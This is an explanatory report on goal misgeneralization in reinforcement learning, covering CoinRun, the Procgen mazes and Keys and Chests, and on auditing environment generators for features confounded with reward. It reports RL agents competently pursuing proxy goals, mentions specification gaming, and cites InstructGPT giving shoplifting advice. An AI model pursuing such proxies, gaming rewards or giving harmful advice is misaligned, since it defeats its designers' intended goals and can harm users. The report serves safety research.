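# Finding which training features are confounded with an agent's intended goal

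## What does it mean for a feature to be confounded with the intended goal?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule by which the agent chooses its actions, usually in the form of a neural network. Designers pick the reward to match their intended goal, the thing they want the agent to pursue, but no step of training writes that goal into the network. Training only selects for whatever earned reward in the situations it contained. If something else always accompanied the reward in those situations, the agent may have learned to pursue that instead. A feature is confounded with the intended goal when it varies so closely with reward in training that observers can't tell from the agent's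 behavior there whether it pursues the feature or the goal.

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. To test whether agents could play levels they hadn't seen, Cobbe and colleagues wrote a program that generates levels at random under fixed rules. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a generator that varies the number and type of platform sections, the position of crates, and the position and type of obstacles. The coin is at the far right in every level.

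In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents ran and jumped as competently as before, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

The agent did pick up some coins, since an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may still have influenced it slightly. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible.

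### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

"Go to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal. It earns similar reward to the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior in some other situations. Goal misgeneralization is the failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal.

An agent can fail in a new situation because it no longer acts competently or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe both failures in an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in a hidden order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it faithfully and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. It would have scored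 better by doing nothing. Competence makes the second failure worse, because the agent can reach bad outcomes that an incompetent one would never reach.

An agent's "goal" here describes its behavior. Shah and colleagues require only that the behavior amounts to performing some task well, not that the agent represents a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues tried to make the idea measurable by comparing two explanations of a recorded run τ. The first is that τ came from an agent optimizing some reward function, with the probability averaged over many possible reward functions. The second is that τ came from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without pursuing any aim. If the agent explanation gives τ the higher probability on average but the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal.

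In a small grid world, the measure gave sensible results. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to runs where the agent headed efficiently for the goal's old location, and about 0.07 to runs where the agent wandered at random until it reached one memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the games goal-directedness is judged by watching the agent's behavior.

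Shah and colleagues, unlike Langosco and colleagues, also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task. An agent that could not reach a coin in the middle of the level at all would have a capability problem, whatever goal it seemed to pursue.

### Why more reward does not help

In the original CoinRun levels, a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end make the same jumps, dodge the same saws and collect the same 10 points. The training algorithm learns only from observations, actions and rewards, which are identical for both policies, so nothing in the data favors either one. Generating more levels under the same rules doesn't change this.

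*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) puts this in general form. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals when both goals have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. The paper proves that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof assumes that the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training. In practice, network architecture and learning algorithm favor some equally good policies over others, and this bias may happen to favor the intended goal, so the theorem doesn't establish how likely the wrong goal is.

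In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by scoring each flight as a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it travels at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most. In both of her training choices, she takes the only non-stop flight. The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce both choices too, but they describe someone who likes expensive flights and flying at night. The number of stops decided both choices, so they don't establish even whether the other two weights are positive or negative.

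### Distinguishing levels

Complete ambiguity is an extreme case, and an audit needs a definition that works level by level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply one. Let θ stand for a level and π for a policy. Write V(π, θ) for the expected return of π in θ under the intended goal, meaning the sum of rewards the policy collects on average, with later rewards discounted. Write Ṽ(π, θ) for the same quantity under the proxy goal. A level θ is non-distinguishing when

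argmax Ṽ(·, θ) ⊆ argmax V(·, θ).

In words, every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the intended goal. Training there can never count against optimal pursuit of the proxy, because such pursuit already earns the highest return available. For a constant C ≥ 0, a level is C-distinguishing when at least one policy π in argmax Ṽ(·, θ) has

V(π, θ) < max V(·, θ) − C,

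so that some optimal way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than C. With C = 0 every level belongs to one class or the other. A larger C leaves some levels in neither class, those where the proxy costs something but never more than C.

The first definition requires inclusion in only one direction. For example, a level might have two equally short routes to the coin, and the proxy goal might be to reach the coin by the upper one. The two goals have different sets of optimal policies, so Friedl and colleagues would not call the level ambiguous. It is still non-distinguishing, since an agent that prefers the upper route loses no reward. The one-way test is more useful for an audit because the concern is whether training discourages the proxy, and a level that merely permits other behavior does not discourage it.

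The second definition requires only that some proxy-optimal policy fall short on the intended goal, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "possibly" distinguishing. Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the corner of a maze where the cheese used to be. Two equally short routes lead there, and the cheese now lies on one of them. A mouse that takes that route eats the cheese on its way and earns full reward, but a mouse that takes the other route does not. If the cheese lay on every shortest route, the level would not distinguish the goals, even with the cheese far from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore describe levels with displaced cheese in their maze experiments as distinguishing only "in most cases".

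They write α for the share of the training distribution that falls on distinguishing levels and β for the corresponding share in deployment, with α smaller than β. An α near zero with a β near one is dangerous because the agent almost never has a reason to drop the proxy during training but has one on almost every level in deployment. In the modified games of Langosco and colleagues, α = 0. Experiments that vary the share of distinguishing levels have found that an agent can keep the proxy even when α is small but positive.

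### What proxies look like

A fixed location can be confounded with the goal, just as a direction was in CoinRun. In the standard Maze game, also from the Procgen suite of generated environments, a mouse has to find cheese placed at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues fixed the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they then placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. An auditor could have caught this confound by reading the generator, since the cheese's coordinates never change during training.

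Confounds in appearance are less obvious. In a second version of the maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so no location could serve as a proxy. After training, Langosco and colleagues offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Every training level rewarded both seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the agent to seek lines, color was the proxy and this is goal misgeneralization. If they wanted it to seek yellow things, the agent did well.

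"It prefers yellow" is too simple a description. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. When they replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents preferred the green line to the yellow gem, though others still preferred the gem. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green with no blue. Most likely, each agent had learned to find the goal through one particular channel. The choice of channel seems to have been arbitrary, because retraining with only the random seed changed could reverse an agent's preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape carried over more strongly than color in their own mazes.

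A proxy can also be a means to the intended end. In the Keys and Chests game, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key let it open another chest. They then gave it twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the key icons in its own inventory display. The agent may have learned to pursue keys partly because it collected them more often than it opened chests, so they gave it more frequent signs of progress.

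Shah and colleagues found a similar case in which longer episodes were enough to reveal the problem, without redesigned test levels. Their agent earned reward for apples, lost it when monsters attacked, and could pick up shields for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent killed most of the monsters early and kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so training did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart, but ignoring that information reduced the agent's reward too little to correct its behavior.

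The same thing can happen to a language model without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns that the model had to ask about, so a question came before the answer in all ten examples. Gopher then asked the right questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" even though there were no unknowns to ask about.

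### When the reward itself is wrong

Agents also do unwanted things because someone chose the reward badly. If the designers of CoinRun had given the agent a small reward for every step to the right, an agent that ran past the coin might have been maximizing its reward. This is called specification gaming. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with goal misgeneralization, which can occur even when the specification is correct. In the real CoinRun, the agent got no reward for reaching the right-hand end unless the coin was there.

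An agent's score on the reward function that trained it usually distinguishes goal misgeneralization from a misspecified reward. Under a misspecified reward the agent behaves badly but scores well, whereas Langosco and colleagues point out that under goal misgeneralization it scores poorly. This check needs a reward function that can still be evaluated in the new situation, which a game provides and human feedback often does not. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have contained so few harmful requests that no example contradicted the proxy "give an informative answer". But the human raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may well have preferred the harmful answer, so Shah and colleagues list the case as only a possible example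 of goal misgeneralization.

A confounded feature and a misspecified reward need different fixes. A confounded feature calls for training situations in which the feature and the intended goal no longer coincide. If the reward is misspecified, those same situations would train the wrong goal more thoroughly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that the reward signal is reliable in levels that distinguish the feature from the goal, though they acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. An auditor who finds a rare exception in the training data should therefore check whether the reward there matched the intended goal before counting the exception as evidence against the proxy.

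### A looser sense of "confounded"

In causal inference, "confounded" has a stricter meaning. *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele* (Ikram, 2019) defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example that people who carry cigarette lighters have more strokes, because smoking leads to both. Machine learning mostly identifies correlations without modeling causes, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which argues that the causal view helps explain where spurious correlations come from.

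CoinRun fits this pattern if we treat the generator's placement rule as the common cause that puts the coin and wall together. Keys and Chests does not fit, because picking up a key is a step toward opening a chest. The proxy is therefore one of the causes of reward, and an analyst looking only for common causes would miss it.

Both games fit the meaning of confounding in experimental design. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines it as losing the ability to estimate some effects separately. For example, an engineer who wants to save on test runs may set a third factor equal to the product of the first two in every run. The engineer then cannot tell from the data whether a change in the result came from the third factor or from the other two acting together. This confounding results from the choice of runs and is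 not evidence of how the factors are causally related. CoinRun's training levels have the same defect because the coin was at the end of the level in every run.

### The order of work

An audit starts by listing candidate proxies, which are goals the agent may have learned, judging by the generator, the training data or the agent's mistakes. Shah and colleagues note that training leaves countless features fixed, such as the absence of a pandemic while an assistant learned to schedule dinners. In principle, any of these features could have shaped what the agent pursues, so the list has no natural end. The auditor can't test every candidate either. Each training run by Langosco and colleagues took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, and to tell just two candidates apart, "move right" and "move to the wall", they had to build levels with an end wall the agent could pass through.

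The next step is to estimate which candidate goals the agent is likely to have learned, given how well each one predicted reward and how easily this kind of network learns it. It makes sense to choose decorrelation tests only after that. These tests put the agent in situations where two candidate goals call for different behavior, and they are best used on candidates that are both likely to have been learned and harmful if they were.

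## How can an environment generator be audited for features that track reward?

An auditor can draw up a first list of candidate proxies before anyone trains an agent, because an environment generator is a program that can be inspected and run as many times as needed. The auditor reads the placement rules, samples many levels, logs features of the levels and of the states and paths within them, and measures how closely each feature tracks reward.

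Researchers have documented generators' rules, profiled large samples of levels, and defined the levels that separate a proxy from the intended goal. The measures of association are standard statistics. This report combines these parts into one audit, but the studies described below did not test the combination as a way of finding proxies.

### Reading the placement rules

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* describes the rules of all 16 Procgen games. The generators usually place objects uniformly at random among the valid locations, so an auditor should look for rewarded objects that are placed differently. According to the paper, CoinRun's coin is at the far right, so the auditor should list "go right" as a candidate before any sampling or training.

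Ninja has the same problem. The player earns its reward by collecting a mushroom at the end of the level, so an agent could learn to head for the end and ignore the mushroom. The problem is milder in Climber. Its final platform always holds a star, while other platforms get stars only with some fixed probability, so reaching the last platform always earns some reward. But an agent that skipped stars on the way up would miss the larger reward for collecting them all.

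Even when the agent's goal is to reach a place, the direction of travel can be a confound if it is always the same. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote a generator for Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger. The generator always puts the player in the lowest empty row and the goal in the highest. They suspect that this made navigation easier to learn than in their other games. They did not move the goal, so their results don't show whether the agent was heading for the goal or just going up.

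The display can also contain features that track reward. In Jumper, the agent is rewarded only for collecting a carrot, and the screen includes a compass that shows the carrot's direction and distance. An agent that learned to bring the distance reading down to zero would collect the carrot in every training level. It would fail only if the compass broke or pointed at something else.

Constants are easier to overlook than rules about position, which are easy to spot because a programmer had to write them. In the yellow-line maze of Langosco and colleagues, no placement rule would have led an auditor to notice the line's fixed color and shape. An auditor should write down everything about a rewarded object that stays the same in all levels, including its image, size and surroundings. One rule can also produce several candidates. CoinRun's coin is always next to a wall, so the rule that fixes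 its position yields both "move right" and "move to the wall".

Documentation is often incomplete. Procgen's entry for Maze describes the maze's shape and size but not the cheese's location, so the auditor has to check the code. The rules in the code can also interact. Many generators finish by discarding unsolvable levels, which can create correlations that no single rule contains. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes a generator for the team game Capture the Flag whose final check requires the two flags to be at least six cells apart. Among small levels, this check favors those with bases far from the center, although the rule that sets a level's size doesn't involve the bases.

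Procgen's designers also ran a check that needs no list of features. To find out what score an agent can get trivially, they trained policies that could not see the screen. In CoinRun the blind score was about 5 out of 10, which means blind running and jumping reached the coin in about half the levels. A high blind score suggests the reward is in a predictable place, but it can have other causes. In the harder version of Maze, the score was about 4 out of 10 even though the cheese is placed at random. Some of those mazes are only three cells wide, so wandering was probably enough to find it. A low score doesn't rule out a predictable reward location either. In the harder version of Ninja, the blind score was only about 2 out of 10, although the mushroom that gives the reward is at the end of every level.

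### Sampling the right levels

The sample has to come from the distribution the agent trains on, which may differ from the generator's default output. Justesen and colleagues used one training method that made levels harder as the agent improved. In the game Solarfox, the agent trained this way hovered near its starting point and collected nearby diamonds. They think the most likely reason is that the easy levels have diamonds near the start and the agent never advanced to the hard ones. A sample of hard levels could have missed this pattern. When difficulty changes during training, the auditor should sample at each stage and weight the stages by how long the agent spends in them.

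An agent trained on a fixed set of levels can also learn features that identify individual levels. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They then used a simple classifier to predict which level the agent was in, using only the activations from one late layer of the agent's network. The classifier was right 49% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

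In BigFish, where the player grows by eating smaller fish, some levels have a distinctive background. Garcin and colleagues point out that an agent could use this background to work out when and where fish will appear. Across all the levels the generator can produce, the background is unrelated to the fish, so a large fresh sample would show no correlation between them. But within the 200 training levels, a background that occurs only once predicts everything else about its level. If the auditor knows which levels the agent will train on, those are the levels to log, alongside a fresh sample for comparison.

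Small training sets contain accidental correlations too. Two unrelated features measured on n levels typically have a correlation of around 1/√n in size, which is 0.07 for 200 levels and 0.003 for 100,000. The agent can learn from these accidental correlations just as it can from correlations in the rules.

### What to log

McKee and colleagues profiled their generators to document how varied the training levels were. They generated 100,000 Capture the Flag levels and plotted the distributions of four features: the straight-line distance between the flags, the walking distance, the ratio of the two, and the share of cells without walls. For each feature, they also showed the levels with the lowest, median and highest values. Plots like these show how much a feature varies, but not whether it tracks reward.

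They also don't show a regularity that is clear from the generator's rules. The generator searches from the top left, makes the first room it finds into the red team's base, and puts the blue team's base on the right, so a red player always has to fetch the flag from the right-hand side of the map. Swapping the two teams in every level would leave all four distributions unchanged. An agent may not be able to learn "go right" from this, because each player sees only a small window that turns with the player. An auditor should log positions both on the map and relative to the agent, since a regularity that the agent can't perceive is a weak candidate for a confound.

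Justesen and colleagues looked for structure without choosing features in advance. They generated 1,000 levels for each of four games and recorded each level as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each combination of tile type and grid cell. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, reduced each list to two numbers, and a clustering algorithm then grouped the levels. The Solarfox levels fell into three groups, according to whether they contained green diamonds, blue diamonds or both. The Frogs levels fell into 19 groups, because roads and rivers run across the whole level.

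The method was meant to compare generated levels with human-made ones, and it did this well. For instance, it showed that a human-made Frogs level with a river on its starting row was unlike anything the generator produced. It is much less useful for finding confounds, because principal component analysis doesn't capture features that never vary. The clusters therefore can't show that the goal in Frogs is always in the top row.

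Garcin and colleagues came closest to logging features against reward. In their mazes, the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and the generator places moss and lava as clues to the goal's location. Moss is more likely on floor tiles near the goal, and lava is more likely to replace walls far from the goal. For each level, they computed the probability of finding each tile type at each walking distance from the goal, then averaged over levels. They used these averages to check whether various ways of producing extra training levels preserved the clues. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, their own method scored 0.11 and purely random placement scored 0.42.

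An auditor running the same calculation would immediately find that moss tracks the goal. The designers wanted the agent to use moss, so this doesn't make it a problem. Measures of association can't separate a useful clue from an unwanted goal. The auditor has to ask what the agent should do if the moss leads one way and the goal is in plain view in the other direction.

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of correlation worth logging. A distraction correlation links a part of the scene that matters for the task to a part that doesn't. In the paper's Lift task, a robot arm must pick up a cube that is green whenever it lies on the left of the table and red whenever it's on the right. A composition correlation links two parts that both matter. In the Stack task, the cube and a plate always lie on the same side.

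Ding and colleagues trained agents with a standard algorithm and then changed the correlation, for example by putting green cubes on the right. As a fraction of the reward before the change, the reward afterward was 0.58 in Lift and 0.26 in Stack. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.81 across all eight of their driving and robotics tasks, with severe drops for both kinds of correlation. These drops show that the agents depended on the correlation, but not whether they then pursued something else competently or simply failed.

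An auditor should compare features with one another as well as with reward. In Lift, the cube's color predicts its position, but picking up a green cube earns as much as picking up a red one, so an audit that compared each feature only with reward would miss the correlation. Procgen's Leaper has such a correlation in its rules, since levels with more lanes of road also tend to have more lanes of river.

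The failures that Langosco and colleagues produced suggest other features to include: directions of travel, fixed locations, every visible property of the rewarded object, and anything the agent has to collect or do first. Forty features make 780 pairs, and some of those will look related by chance. When the agent trains on an unlimited supply of levels, the auditor can easily generate a fresh sample and test the strongest pairs again.

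### Levels, states and paths

A feature can look perfectly informative or entirely uninformative about reward, depending on what the auditor counts as one observation. Suppose the auditor makes a table of CoinRun levels, with one row per level and columns for the coin's color, the coin's position and the reward the agent collected. In every row, the coin is yellow and at the far right. A column that never changes can't correlate with anything, so the auditor would miss the coin's position, the best-known confound in the field. The correlations that do appear will mostly reflect difficulty. For example, an agent might do worse in levels with more obstacles, but that is little reason to treat "avoid obstacles" as a rival goal.

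An auditor can find features that track reward by making a table with one row per state and comparing the states in which the agent receives reward with those in which it doesn't. In CoinRun, the agent is touching something yellow and standing at the far right of the level in every rewarded state, and it rarely does either in other states.

But a table of states doesn't show the correlation in Lift. The cube keeps its color throughout a level, and reward is equally common with both colors, so color looks irrelevant. Only a comparison across levels shows that the cube's color predicts its location.

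An auditor can detect some proxies only by examining the agent's whole path. In Keys and Chests, picking up a key earns nothing, so keys look useless if the auditor compares rewarded with unrewarded moments. The full path shows that the agent needs a key before every reward. For each path, the auditor should log what happened before each reward, how often and in what order. Logging the distance to the nearest reward also helps detect features like moss, which become more common as the agent approaches the goal.

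In a small maze, the auditor can list every reachable state. In larger environments, the states have to come from recorded play by a solver, a random policy or a partly trained agent, each of which visits different states. Recorded play captures correlations that appear only during play, such as the opponent's paddle following the ball in Pong, but it also contains correlations created by the agent's own behavior.

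### Measuring the association

Let X be 1 when the feature is present in an observation and 0 when it isn't, and let Y be 1 when there is a reward and 0 when there isn't. The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

A = (number of observations with X = Y) / n.

The rate at which a feature agrees with reward is easy to explain but misleading when rewards are rare. If only 1% of states carry a reward, a feature that never occurs still agrees with reward in 99% of states.

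Correlation allows for how common the feature and the reward are:

r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y).

Here cov(X, Y) is the covariance, which is positive when X and Y tend to be high together, and σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is undefined when either variable never changes, because the formula then divides by zero. For features with more than two values, correlation measures only straight-line relationships. For example, if the reward can be at either end of a corridor but never in the middle, the correlation between reward and position can be zero.

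Mutual information catches the corridor as well:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. This is the average number of bits that X provides about Y, and it is zero only when the two are independent. Dividing it by H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), the total uncertainty about reward, gives the share of that uncertainty that the feature removes. Estimates from small samples run too high, especially for features with many possible values. A simple correction is to shuffle the feature's values at random, calculate the mutual information again and see how much remains.

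These measures take one feature at a time, but the auditor also wants to know whether training gives the agent any reason to follow the intended goal over the feature. That calls for a measure of conditional dependence, such as conditional mutual information:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ].

The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the information that X provides about Y among observations with the same value of Z. Let X be a feature, Y the reward, and G a variable that is 1 when the agent reaches the intended goal, such as the coin in CoinRun, where reward depends only on the coin. The useful quantity for an audit is I(G; Y | X), the information that the coin still provides about reward once the feature is known. When it is near zero, an agent that tracks only the feature can already predict reward almost perfectly. I(X; Y | G) is zero for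 every feature in CoinRun, so an auditor who relied on it would miss confounded features such as "far right".

Ding and colleagues have a search method that an auditor could borrow to find exceptions. Given a state s and a feature i, they look for another state k that maximizes

(s_i − k_i)² / Σ_{j≠i} (s_j − k_j)²,

that is, a state that differs greatly in feature i and little in anything else. They used the pairs to swap values between states and so create new training data. An auditor could use the same search to ask whether the generator ever varies a feature on its own. If even the best match for a differently colored cube also has the cube in a different place, color and position have not come apart in the sample. Ding and colleagues tested their method only on states described by a short list of numbers, at most 110 of them, so it would need adapting for images.

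### A worked example

In this example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that usually lies on a dish. The maze is loosely based on one from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and the numbers are invented. The auditor samples 1,000 levels, each with 100 reachable cells, one of which holds the cheese. Treating every cell as an observation gives 1,000 rewarded cells and 99,000 unrewarded ones.

| Feature of the cell (invented data) | Rewarded cells with it | Unrewarded cells with it | Agreement rate | Correlation | Share of uncertainty removed |
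|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds something yellow | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Holds the dish | 980 | 20 | 99.96% | 0.98 | 95% |
| Is a dead end | 600 | 19,400 | 80.2% | 0.10 | 7% |
| Holds something red | 0 | 0 | 99% | undefined | 0% |

The agreement rate ranks "holds something red" above "is a dead end", although nothing in any of the mazes is red. The other two measures don't have this problem. Yellow and the dish are clearly the strongest candidates. Dead ends are a weak candidate because, although the cheese is in a dead end more often than expected by chance, 97% of dead ends are empty.

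Conditional mutual information separates the top two features, the dish and yellow things. If the auditor knows which cell holds the dish, 5% of the uncertainty about reward remains, and the location of the cheese accounts for it. The cheese adds no information once the auditor knows which cell holds something yellow. Training would therefore give the agent a little evidence against "go to the dish" and none against "go to yellow things".

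The table misses one more regularity. The cheese is in the left half of the maze in 450 of the 500 levels with brick walls, but in only 50 of the other 500, which have hedges. Every cell in a level has the same kind of wall, so the correlation between wall type and reward across cells is exactly zero. A second table, with one row per level, shows a correlation of 0.8 between brick walls and cheese on the left. The candidate proxy is "go left in brick mazes and right in hedge mazes".

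The auditor can now estimate α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, for each candidate. The dish lies apart from the cheese in 20 levels, but the cheese may still lie on every shortest route to the dish. To check this, the auditor deletes the cheese's cell from the map and measures the distance to the dish again. If the distance hasn't changed, some shortest route avoids the cheese, and the level is distinguishing. If this happens in 17 of the 20 levels, the estimate of α for the dish is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3%. Calculations like this are practical in grid mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a graph algorithm to find the best possible return in each of their levels.

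### When the sample contains no exceptions

No level in the example separates the cheese from "something yellow". If the code always draws the cheese with the same yellow image and makes nothing else yellow, α for this candidate is exactly zero, which no sample could establish as firmly. When the code is too complicated to settle the question, the sample provides an upper bound on α.

Suppose that a share α of levels are distinguishing and that the auditor draws n levels independently. The probability that none of them is distinguishing is (1 − α)ⁿ. The largest α that would still produce such a sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

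(1 − α)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − α) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small α, ln(1 − α) ≈ −α, so α ≈ 3/n. An auditor who finds no distinguishing level among n can therefore say with 95% confidence that α is below about 3/n. The bound is 0.3% for 1,000 levels and 0.003% for 100,000, the sample size that McKee and colleagues used.

The n in this formula is the number of independent levels. The 100,000 cells in the worked example come from only 1,000 levels, so the bound is 3/1,000. Some training methods make new levels by editing old ones, and a batch of near-copies counts as fewer independent levels than it contains. The auditor's test must also detect distinguishing levels reliably. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

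Each bound applies to only one candidate, because the same 1,000 levels can contain no exceptions to "go to yellow things" and 17 to "go to the dish". A low bound is a concern because it means exceptions are rare, but some may still exist. If α is 0.3%, a training set of 100,000 levels would contain about 300 exceptions, and only training experiments can show whether that is enough to change what the agent learns.

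## How many exceptions in training stop an agent from learning a proxy?

A few hundred exceptions among 100,000 levels may make no difference to what an agent learns. In experiments with different games, agents stopped following a proxy once the share of levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, α, reached somewhere between 1% and 10%. But in one maze, agents kept navigating by location even when most levels were, in some sense, exceptions.

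### Why training can tolerate exceptions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can pursue a proxy and still count as well trained. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Since training rarely finds the best policy, they assume it may produce any policy whose average return is within some tolerance ε of the best.

Now take a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. On non-distinguishing levels it earns the maximum, by definition. On distinguishing levels it earns at least 0, and the best policy earns at most 1 there. Writing V* for the best possible return, this gives

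V(π, training) ≥ (1 − α) · V*(non-distinguishing levels) + α · 0 ≥ V*(training) − α.

The policy loses at most α in training, so training may produce it whenever α ≤ ε. In deployment, where a share β of levels are C-distinguishing, it can fall short of the best policy by more than βC.

Suppose that α = 0.01 and that the best policy earns 0.9 on every level. A policy that pursues the proxy might earn 0.9 on 99% of training levels and nothing on the other 1%, for an average of 0.891, which is only 0.009 below the best. If training can stop at any policy whose average is within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this one. The same policy earns nothing in deployment if every level there is distinguishing.

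Like the result that Friedl and colleagues proved for complete ambiguity, this theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. But it also covers training data with a few exceptions.

An α above ε doesn't guarantee safety either, because an agent that follows the proxy may lose little reward on the exceptions. If it loses s on average there, its overall loss in training is αs, and training can leave the proxy in place whenever αs ≤ ε. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 20 steps reduces the reward that follows by only about 2%. An auditor should therefore record both how common the exceptions are and how much reward the proxy loses on them.

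### Experiments that varied the exceptions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three grid worlds. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese normally lies in the top left corner of a maze, and in an exception it can lie anywhere. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and the dish normally share a cell, and in an exception each has its own random position. Keys and Chests normally has 3 keys and 10 chests, and in an exception it has 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of exceptions in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. The researchers tested the trained agents separately on exceptions and on normal levels.

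Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, produced agents that pursued the proxy when α was below about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and below about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. These agents did well on normal levels. On exceptions they still acted competently, but they headed for the corner, collected the dish or hoarded keys.

The absolute number of exceptions was often large. Going by the training settings, each agent in the two cheese mazes saw about 1.6 million levels, so an α of 1% meant about 16,000 exceptions. In Cheese in the Corner, that was too few to stop agents from learning the proxy.

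CoinRun agents needed far fewer exceptions. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced agents' tendency to run past it. More randomization reduced it further. They didn't test any share between 0 and 2%, so the threshold in CoinRun could be lower.

The variety of exceptions matters too. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of the maze and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they relied on location until the region was quite large. With a large region, nearly every level is an exception to "go to the exact corner", but none is an exception to "head for the upper right and look for the cheese there". The same training set can therefore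 have a high α for a narrowly worded candidate proxy and zero for a broader one.

Shah and colleagues got a more encouraging result in CoinRun. They placed the coin at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length with equal probability, so about two-thirds of levels were exceptions. The agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, even though no coin in training was placed before the 80% mark. They also used a different learning algorithm from the maze experiment, along with a network with memory and about 100 million training levels, so comparing the two experiments can't show why a narrow range of exceptions was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze.

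Training on longer episodes also improved the shield-collecting agent. Its original 25-step episodes didn't include stretches with no monsters left. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did encounter such stretches, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

### Why no single threshold carries over

The threshold can change even when the levels stay the same. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's grid six times to make the dish easier to learn from than the cheese. With one copy, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small α, and extra copies made dish-seeking agents much more likely. An auditor who measured only α would miss this difference.

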